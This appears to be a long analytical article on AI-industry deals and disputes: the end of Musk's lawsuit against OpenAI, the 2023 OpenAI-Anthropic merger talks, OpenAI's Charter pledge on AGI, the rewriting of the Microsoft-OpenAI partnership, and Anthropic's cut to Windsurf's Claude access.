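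On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The jurors evidently believed that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. As Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained, they therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break a charitable trust, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. The judge had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created such a trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

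Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that he would find this difficult, because when he should have sued is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding (Fortune, 2026). The finding makes it harder for Musk to argue that OpenAI had long kept him uninformed. But neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether his co-founders were right to refuse him in 2017 or treated him honestly afterwards.

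A second trial is due in March 2027 in Texas, where two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the AI chatbot market. Apple settled in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

### Mergers with one person on both sides

Musk has had far less trouble merging companies he already controls. In March 2025 xAI bought his social network X, formerly Twitter, in exchange for shares. SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, also for shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at about $1tn and xAI at about $250bn. Musk said that AI would soon need more electricity than anyone could easily supply on Earth, and that the combined company would put solar-powered data centres into orbit. A more immediate reason was that xAI was spending heavily on compute, while SpaceX had a profitable business and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

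The merger of SpaceX and xAI avoided most of the usual obstacles. Musk did not have to step aside for anyone, so c was close to zero. He could see both companies' secrets, which removed the disclosure paradox, and he had no rival chief executive to persuade about their prospects. The other shareholders still had reason to worry about the price, because a higher valuation for xAI gave its investors more of SpaceX at the expense of SpaceX's existing shareholders. Someone who controls both companies but owns different fractions of them can gain from a price that is unfair to one side. The merger is therefore good evidence that Musk wanted to combine the companies, but weaker evidence that combining them made them more valuable.

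The merger of a rocket company and an AI company is also an imperfect comparison with OpenAI, because the two were not racing each other. A closer comparison is Google's April 2023 merger of Google Brain with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. The two labs did overlapping research and shared some computers. Sutskever had heard in 2017 that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for more independence, but Google owned the lab and could decide for them. ChatGPT's success a few months before the merger had given Google a strong reason to stop running two separate efforts.

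These cases suggest that leaders' wish for control blocks a merger mainly when they also have the power to refuse it. The cases are too few to prove this, and Musk was involved in most of them. Brockman and Sutskever might have accepted the same terms from someone they trusted more, although their letter also objected to giving anyone that much power. OpenAI's next step fits that objection better than it fits distrust of Musk, because OpenAI accepted billions from Microsoft, a much larger company than Tesla, but on terms that left the non-profit in charge.

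## OpenAI and Anthropic: the merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's founders turned Musk down largely because they did not want to give up control, but in November 2023 the company's board was looking for someone to take over. The directors had just dismissed Sam Altman, and within about two days they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies. The value of control, c in the bargaining condition, should have been unusually small because the leader who would normally have had to step aside was already gone. The talks still ended almost immediately, and two of the directors disagree about who wanted them.

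### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped create the core technology behind ChatGPT. He left in late 2020 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, to found Anthropic. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar) attributes the split to disagreements over AI safety and governance. The Information reported that Amodei and others thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly.

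They had also quarrelled about leadership roles at OpenAI. In a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Ilya Sutskever about his memo criticising Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Sutskever said Altman should have rejected these conditions outright, but admitted he did not know exactly what they were.

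### The weekend after Altman's dismissal

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying.

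On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and removed Brockman from the board. They then approached at least four people about the job of chief executive, including Amodei, according to The Information. The directors raised the idea of a merger to help persuade him. Without one, he would have had to leave his own company to run its largest competitor.

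Sutskever has given the fullest account of what happened next. On the Saturday or the Sunday, he said, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including both Amodeis. He remembered them sounding excited but also describing practical problems. The discussions lasted "extremely briefly", he said.

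On Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Altman and other senior staff agreed to join Microsoft. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's 700-plus employees, including Sutskever, were threatening to resign. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

### What the participants say happened

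Two people briefed on the talks told Dastin and Dugar at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei, and that he had declined both the job and the merger. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first, but he described the proposal as Anthropic's and said it lapsed because Anthropic raised obstacles.

The two accounts of how the talks ended may describe the same event. Listing practical obstacles is a polite way to refuse, and Amodei had reason to be polite to the board of a company he would have to deal with afterwards. He may instead have liked the idea but found that it could not be done.

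Sutskever testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of a merger than he was and that Toner was the most supportive, though he could not remember whether anyone had argued for it. When the transcript became public, Toner wrote a post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, in which she denied arranging the call and disagreed that any directors had supported a merger.

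In May 2026 the jury in Musk's case watched a deposition in which Toner called the idea "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She may have meant the merger or the appointment of Amodei, since the directors had discussed both. Either way, her testimony is compatible with her post, because a director can listen to a proposal without supporting it. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the merger, so he could easily have mistaken the others' willingness to listen for enthusiasm.

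Sutskever took part in the call with Anthropic, so he is a better witness to it than people who only heard about it, but he was recalling it almost two years later, in answer to questions from OpenAI's lawyer. She had just asked about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder associated with Daniela Amodei's husband, and about an article in which Toner had criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Those questions raised the suspicion that Toner had favoured a competitor, but they do little to explain Altman's dismissal, because Sutskever had his own reasons for wanting it. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed the merger talks at the trial and said he had been "not excited" about them.

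It is still unclear who made the first approach. Both 2023 news reports say the board did. Toner denied only that she had made the call happen, so another director could have contacted Anthropic, or Anthropic could have contacted the board.

### Why the talks ended so quickly

When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the practical obstacles were, he said he did not know. Commentators have speculated about them. Marketing AI Institute thought they were "likely related to the complex investor agreements both companies held", but cited no contract or witness.

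It is a reasonable guess, because Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI, competed with Anthropic's investors Google and Amazon. Lawyers would have had to work out whether Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would cover Claude after a merger. If they did, Google and Amazon would have helped pay for a model that Microsoft could use.

Some evidence suggests that Microsoft could not have vetoed a change of leadership at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft's agreements gave it access to OpenAI's technology but no operational control, according to RCPmag's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Semafor also noted that Microsoft had fought Altman's removal by threatening to hire him and his colleagues, rather than by voting against it in the boardroom. This evidence weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because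 a merger might still have needed investors' consent even though a new chief executive did not.

The employees' revolt explains Altman's return better than it explains the end of the merger talks. Sutskever testified that he was sure the merger proposal came before Monday, and that he did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's employees. The board had also hired Shear before nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

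But both sides could probably see the danger before Monday. At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, later testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, in the same live blog).

Suppose OpenAI was worth $80bn with its staff and $10bn without them. If Anthropic's leaders saw a 90% chance that the staff would leave, they should have valued OpenAI at $17bn. The merger would also have made departures more likely. A Reuters investigation published in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that many employees were furious when they heard about the proposal. The board could transfer OpenAI's models and contracts to new leaders, but it could not make the researchers stay. The bargaining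 condition leaves out this risk because it assumes that whatever the owners agree to combine will still be there after the merger.

Distrust between the companies is harder to assess. Anthropic's founders had disagreed with how Altman ran OpenAI, but a merger would have let them run it without him. Sutskever opposed the merger, but when the lawyer asked why, he said only, "I just didn't want to." Anthropic's leaders may also have been wary of the board, which had dismissed Altman without hearing his side or consulting Microsoft. Murati testified that nobody could trust the process the board had followed. Whether any of this affected Anthropic's decision is conjecture.

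Time was short. Sutskever testified that the dismissal was rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience. The board could hire Shear in a day, but a merger would have taken much longer. Microsoft could value Yahoo in 2008 from its published accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. To value each other properly, they would have had to spend weeks studying each other's costs, contracts and unreleased models. US merger review could have added at least another month.

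Sutskever's testimony supports the claim that the talks were short, but not that they failed for lack of time. The best explanation may be that Anthropic's leaders could not tell what they would be getting and had good reason to fear that much of OpenAI's staff would leave. That would explain why they could be excited on the call and still not go ahead.

The same deal would take longer today. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the non-profit's written approval for any merger of the company's material assets. The non-profit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups critical of the restructuring.

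### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Sutskever recalled that when the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this would be consistent with its mission. Her answer has some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

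OpenAI also worried in the Charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

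The promise would not have applied in November 2023, because Anthropic was still well behind OpenAI. It would be hard to trigger even now, because OpenAI named no one else to judge whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and so can decide for itself. Anthropic seems the obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, but shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, Altman said he did not know whether its approach was safe (Katz 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He may well have meant it, but a competitor who wanted to avoid the promise could say the same.

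OpenAI would also have to decide that its rival was close to AGI. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and experts could argue for years about whether a system met that definition. The disclosure paradox would also discourage the rival from showing OpenAI its best evidence.

To meet the Charter's terms, a rival with a better-than-even chance of success would also have to be ahead of OpenAI. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. Someone who believes that will rarely conclude that another company will get there first. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of success within two years, Anthropic would meet the typical condition of a better-than-even chance but might not be ahead, and the Charter has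 no rule for a race that close.

Finally, the other company would have to want the help, which would mean giving a competitor's engineers access to its work. Both companies would also need legal advice about agreeing not to compete.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to step aside and help a single AGI project finish first. It published new principles in April 2026 that did not include this promise, though it wrote that it might need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued "for no one to have the ring", by which he meant sharing the technology widely. That position is hard to reconcile with helping a single project finish first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

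That conclusion may be right about OpenAI's intentions, but OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, the company must adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it remained committed to the promise and to explain how it would fulfill it. OpenAI had given little public indication of how it viewed the commitment.

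### How the two companies sped each other up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but did not release it, and later said it had wanted to do safety research first. OpenAI was working on similar products, and at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

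Daily Sabah attributes this account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the rumour that Claude existed led OpenAI to bring ChatGPT's release forward by more than three months, even though Anthropic had held Claude back. OpenAI would probably have released something like ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT.

Each company later put pressure on the other. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. In late 2025 Anthropic released a much stronger version of its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex, and into software for businesses. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that when either company releases something, people now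 expect the other to do the same soon afterwards.

Relations between the companies also worsened after the merger talks, and some OpenAI employees stayed angry about the proposal long after Altman's return. In February 2026 Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements "deceptive", and in March Amodei accused him of exploiting Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Altman and Amodei, standing side by side on stage at a summit, would not join hands when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the technology executives there to do so.

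Most of the decisions in Reuters' account of the rivalry would make commercial sense even if the two leaders did not dislike each other. A company that sees a competitor succeed with a better programming tool will usually try to improve its own, whoever runs the two companies. Hostility probably matters more when cooperation depends on trust, because each leader has to believe what the other tells him.

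The companies disagree on how to measure revenue. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic counts the full $100 because it regards itself as the seller and Amazon as a distributor. OpenAI counts only what remains after paying its partner, Microsoft, so it would report $80 on a comparable sale. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice. In any new merger talks, the two companies would have to settle this disagreement before they could use revenue to decide how to divide the combined company.

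## Microsoft and OpenAI: how an exclusive partnership came apart

Microsoft relied on contracts with OpenAI and, unlike Musk, never tried to take it over. From 2019 Microsoft supplied money and computers, OpenAI supplied models, and each came to depend on the other for something it could not easily get elsewhere. The two companies have rewritten their agreement three times since the start of 2025. By late 2026 OpenAI was free to sell all its products through Amazon, and Microsoft was offering Anthropic's models and its own alongside OpenAI's.

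### What each side needed in 2019

Microsoft began pursuing OpenAI in 2016, mainly so that Azure, its cloud computing business, could win a well-known customer from Amazon. Amazon had been selling OpenAI $50m worth of computing for $10m, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents from Musk's lawsuit. Microsoft offered $60m worth for the same price, and OpenAI switched.

In August 2017 Altman asked for more computing, worth about $300m at list prices, to continue the Dota 2 project. Microsoft's executives argued about the request for months, according to a trial exhibit described in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Nadella could not tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". But Jason Zander,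 a cloud executive, wrote that his worst case was "having them ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud business, and then share some big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

Judging by these emails, Microsoft probably invested later partly to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. But that motive had not been enough on its own earlier, when Microsoft refused to pay for the Dota project despite the risk, and OpenAI took the work to Google.

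By June 2019 Microsoft had a stronger reason. Scott had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and told Nadella in an email that he was "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella and Scott had also come to think that OpenAI's language models were more promising than other approaches. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, disagreed and wanted the company to build its own AI.

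OpenAI needed capital for compute. It preferred to license some of its technology rather than build a product, which it said would have meant changing its focus (OpenAI, 2019). In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1bn, with an option to invest another $1bn, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would spend some of the money on Microsoft's cloud and had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expected the company to make its money mainly from Azure rather than from the investment, whose returns OpenAI had capped.

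Microsoft also gained a veto over major decisions, including mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes. Investors in the for-profit arm voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft had provided 85% of it. Microsoft could not stop the board from dismissing Altman in November 2023, but the merger with Anthropic discussed that month would probably have needed Microsoft's consent.

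### The 2023 deal and the dependence it created

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2bn more in 2021 and another $10bn in January 2023. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API (OpenAI, 2023), and Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's licence was exclusive in that no third company could have one, but OpenAI could still sell its own products. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models.

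Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI, because a licence does not pass on everything engineers know. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, reported that the number would later become one Microsoft employee for every ten OpenAI employees.

Nadella had worried about the deal while preparing it. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system in the early 1980s, but Microsoft sold the same software to IBM's competitors and eventually outgrew IBM. On the witness stand in May 2026, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. He said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own AI teams, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

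Building its Copilot assistants around OpenAI's models exposed Microsoft to hold-up, the risk that a supplier will use a customer's dependence to demand better terms. The licence gave Microsoft some protection. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Nadella assured customers that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", as Field and Lopatto reported from the trial. He meant that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the computers that ran OpenAI's models, its own products built on them and its own service for selling access to them.

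However, Microsoft could not build the next model with the licence alone. It therefore set up a subsidiary that weekend to employ Altman and his colleagues, and estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25bn. This was the closest Microsoft came to acquiring OpenAI, although it would have hired the staff without buying the company.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft just as heavily. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI could not rent more computers from Amazon because its contract made Azure its only supplier.

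Microsoft benefited from OpenAI's dependence without having to threaten anyone. Mira Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100m in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. While Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, Nadella objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because they had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella pointed out in court that OpenAI had asked for his opinion and could have ignored it. But OpenAI would have found that difficult, because Microsoft was its only cloud supplier and its largest investor.

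### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's main leverage against Microsoft was a clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. In 2019, OpenAI had offered to license only "pre-AGI" technology. The exclusion was supposed to protect the non-profit's mission by keeping a commercial partner from controlling technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone. But OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and that decision would have cut Microsoft off from later models.

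If Microsoft had expected to earn $10bn a year from products that used OpenAI's models, and had needed three years to replace those models, a declaration of AGI could have put up to $30bn of earnings at risk. Microsoft might reasonably have given up several billion dollars to avoid one. OpenAI could therefore have benefited from the clause without making the declaration.

The two companies later agreed on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors could receive, about $100bn in total, according to documents that The Information obtained and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) summarised. The test has little to do with intelligence, but it makes sense as protection for investors, because OpenAI could not cut them off until its technology could repay them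 in full. Microsoft had projected in January 2023 that its own return would be $92bn.

The protection was still imperfect. OpenAI's board might have relied on an optimistic forecast that a system could earn $100bn, before it had earned that much. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. A court would then have had to judge a forecast about a technology nobody had sold before.

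### The terms and how they changed

| Date | Cloud supply | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Payments and investment | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | Commercial licence to pre-AGI technology | Microsoft invests $1bn | Microsoft has no rights to AGI |
| January 2023 | Azure runs all research, products and API | Exclusive licence, but OpenAI may sell its own products | Microsoft invests $10bn | OpenAI's board can end Microsoft's rights to later models |
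| January 2025 | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity; the API stays on Azure | Rights run to 2030 | Revenue sharing in both directions runs to 2030 | No announced change |
| October 2025 | OpenAI promises to buy $250bn more from Azure; first refusal ends; the API stays on Azure until AGI | Models and products to 2032, even after AGI; research methods to 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first | Microsoft holds about 27%; revenue sharing lasts until AGI | An independent panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
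| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell everything on any cloud; new products normally reach Azure first | Non-exclusive licence to models and products until 2032 | OpenAI pays 20% until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft stops paying | AGI no longer affects OpenAI's payments |

### How OpenAI loosened the exclusivity in 2025

OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was providing. According to heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*, Altman had complained several times about the shortage. On 21 January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre venture, Microsoft (2025) said OpenAI could build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new work before using another supplier.

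Being able to match other suppliers' offers suited Microsoft quite well. It could take the contracts it wanted and leave the rest to others, along with the risk of building data centres that OpenAI might not need. The arrangement was less good for OpenAI, because other suppliers had little reason to spend months preparing an offer that Microsoft could match.

By then OpenAI was trying to free its for-profit arm from the limits on investors' returns. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but one of its executives, Michael Wetter, confirmed in a deposition that its veto right from 2019 covered the change. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Microsoft could have cost OpenAI that money by delaying its approval, so it was in a strong position to ask for something in return.

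The companies also had to agree on Microsoft's stake in the new OpenAI. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122bn and $177bn, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353bn. A low valuation probably helped Microsoft because its claim on profits was capped. A claim worth $60bn, for example, would be 40% of a company worth $150bn but 17% of one worth $353bn.

They settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment reduced to about 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October. Microsoft (2025) valued the stake at about $135bn. OpenAI's merger talks had never got as far as settling a price, but Microsoft and OpenAI could not simply walk away because they had a deadline and already owned parts of the same business.

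Microsoft obtained rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and OpenAI could no longer trigger the clause by itself. The panel's decision would still end the revenue sharing, the exclusive rights and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. Microsoft was now free to develop AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, the contract limited how much compute it could use, but the limit was far above what leading models needed at the time.

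In exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38bn contract with Amazon's cloud business.

### Amazon and the changes of 2026

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI, expanded the two companies' cloud contract by $100bn over eight years, and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, according to index.vn. OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips.

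OpenAI had promised Microsoft that its API would run only on Azure, so the companies disagreed about what Amazon could sell. In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure still had exclusive rights to "stateless" API calls, in which the model keeps no memory of earlier requests. That seemed to let Amazon run software agents that remember their work, but any stateless call those agents made to an OpenAI model would have to go through Azure. Frontier would also stay on Azure.

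The statement sounded friendly, but *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* cites a Financial Times report that Microsoft had considered legal action to enforce its rights. Microsoft never sued, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company. The arrangement remained awkward for OpenAI, whose revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited how many business customers OpenAI could reach.

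The companies settled the matter on 27 April. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described as what Microsoft got in exchange for giving up exclusivity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, promised that OpenAI's models would be available within weeks on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

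OpenAI's own payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 whether or not it reached AGI, but the total would be capped, at $38bn according to The Information. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after taking in $190bn. If it took in $400bn by 2030, Microsoft would receive $42bn less than it would have without the cap. Under the old terms, the payments would have ended once the panel verified AGI. If that had happened after OpenAI had taken in only $100bn, Microsoft would have received just $20bn.

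Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, which seems right for the payments and for Microsoft's rights to models and products. But AGI may still end Microsoft's access to the confidential research methods before 2030, because the companies did not mention those methods in April.

### The partners as competitors

Microsoft now has sources of models other than OpenAI. It has added Anthropic's Claude to parts of Copilot (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). In June 2026 it presented its own frontier models, called MAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) linked them to Microsoft's new freedom to compete with OpenAI. Microsoft released more of its own models in November (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). It is thus doing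 some of what Gates recommended in 2019, while still holding a licence to OpenAI's models.

These models make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI as a supplier, but it still depends on OpenAI as a customer. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1bn in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6bn at the end of that period (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). By one estimate, about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

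If OpenAI moved its work elsewhere or could not pay, Microsoft would have data centres to fill. It could rent most of them to other companies while AI chips are scarce, so depending on OpenAI as a customer is less dangerous than having a product that works with only one supplier's models. It would become more dangerous if demand for computing fell, because other AI companies would probably be cutting back at the same time.

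### Whether the partnership failed

The partnership looks like a failure if its purpose was to keep OpenAI exclusive to Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft still expected its exclusive rights to OpenAI's API to last until 2030, but it gave them up 15 months later. OpenAI's models went on sale through Amazon, much as Zander had feared, and Microsoft had considered suing over the dispute.

The partnership did much better when judged by what each side needed in 2019. OpenAI got the computers it used to train the models behind ChatGPT, and its revenue grew from $2bn in 2023 to more than $20bn in 2025. Microsoft got models that Google did not have, and by October 2025 its $13bn investment had become a stake worth ten times as much. Nobody can know how Microsoft would have done by following Gates's advice, but Nadella's choice was not a disaster. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage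 Contract* was probably right that the two companies were renegotiating rather than breaking up.

OpenAI's growth best explains the changes of 2025. By July 2026 its compute commitments were more than two and a half times what it had promised to buy from Azure in October 2025. Microsoft would have taken an enormous risk by supplying all of that alone, and it could shift part of the risk to other providers by letting OpenAI buy from them.

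The April 2026 change is harder to explain in this way, because it was about selling models, not finding computers. Some businesses had used Azure because it offered OpenAI's API and Amazon did not, and Microsoft lost that advantage. But Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own sales. As a large shareholder, it would also benefit from whatever OpenAI sold through Amazon, which gave it less reason to go to court than a supplier without a stake would have had.

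## Windsurf and the refusal of access to rival models

While OpenAI was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft in mid-2025, it was trying to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose software helps programmers write code. Windsurf relied on models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, Google hired Windsurf's founders, and Cognition, a smaller start-up, bought the rest of the company.

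### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's response

OpenAI had first approached Anysphere, which makes a competing tool called Cursor, but Anysphere did not want to sell (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*). Windsurf, which had been seeking investment at a valuation of $2.85bn, reportedly agreed in early May to sell to OpenAI for $3bn. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounts that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, promised a "big announcement" for the next day, but none came.

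A coding tool of this kind sends a programmer's request and the relevant code to a model through an API, then displays the answer. Its maker can let programmers choose among several models. Claude was a popular choice, but Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic launched it that May. Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin seemed to have direct access from the start, according to The American Bazaar.

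In early June Anthropic also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for older Claude models. Mohan complained of "less than five days of notice" (DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*). Programmers could still use Claude inside Windsurf, but many now needed their own Anthropic account.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of the news that OpenAI was buying the company. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of compute, which fits with the first reason, since a supplier that cannot serve everyone will naturally drop a customer it expects to lose. But as far as anyone outside knew, Windsurf was still independent, as *Windsurf,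 acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (Techzine, 2025) points out. It lost access because of a sale that neither company had announced and that never went through.

Anthropic's decision also made Windsurf less valuable to OpenAI. If a third of Windsurf's business came from programmers who would leave without Claude, a company worth $3bn on its own would be worth only $2bn to OpenAI, before counting any gain from combining the two. An AI company that buys a tool running on its rivals' models can therefore destroy part of the tool's value. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for a lower price, but any AI company considering such a purchase would now have to allow for this loss.

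### Microsoft's rights and the end of the deal

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also covered the technology of any company OpenAI bought. The companies would have had to negotiate an exception for Windsurf, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). Without one, OpenAI would have paid $3bn for technology that Microsoft could use to improve GitHub Copilot. OpenAI suggested that an exception might spare both companies trouble with regulators, since Microsoft already owned a competing product.

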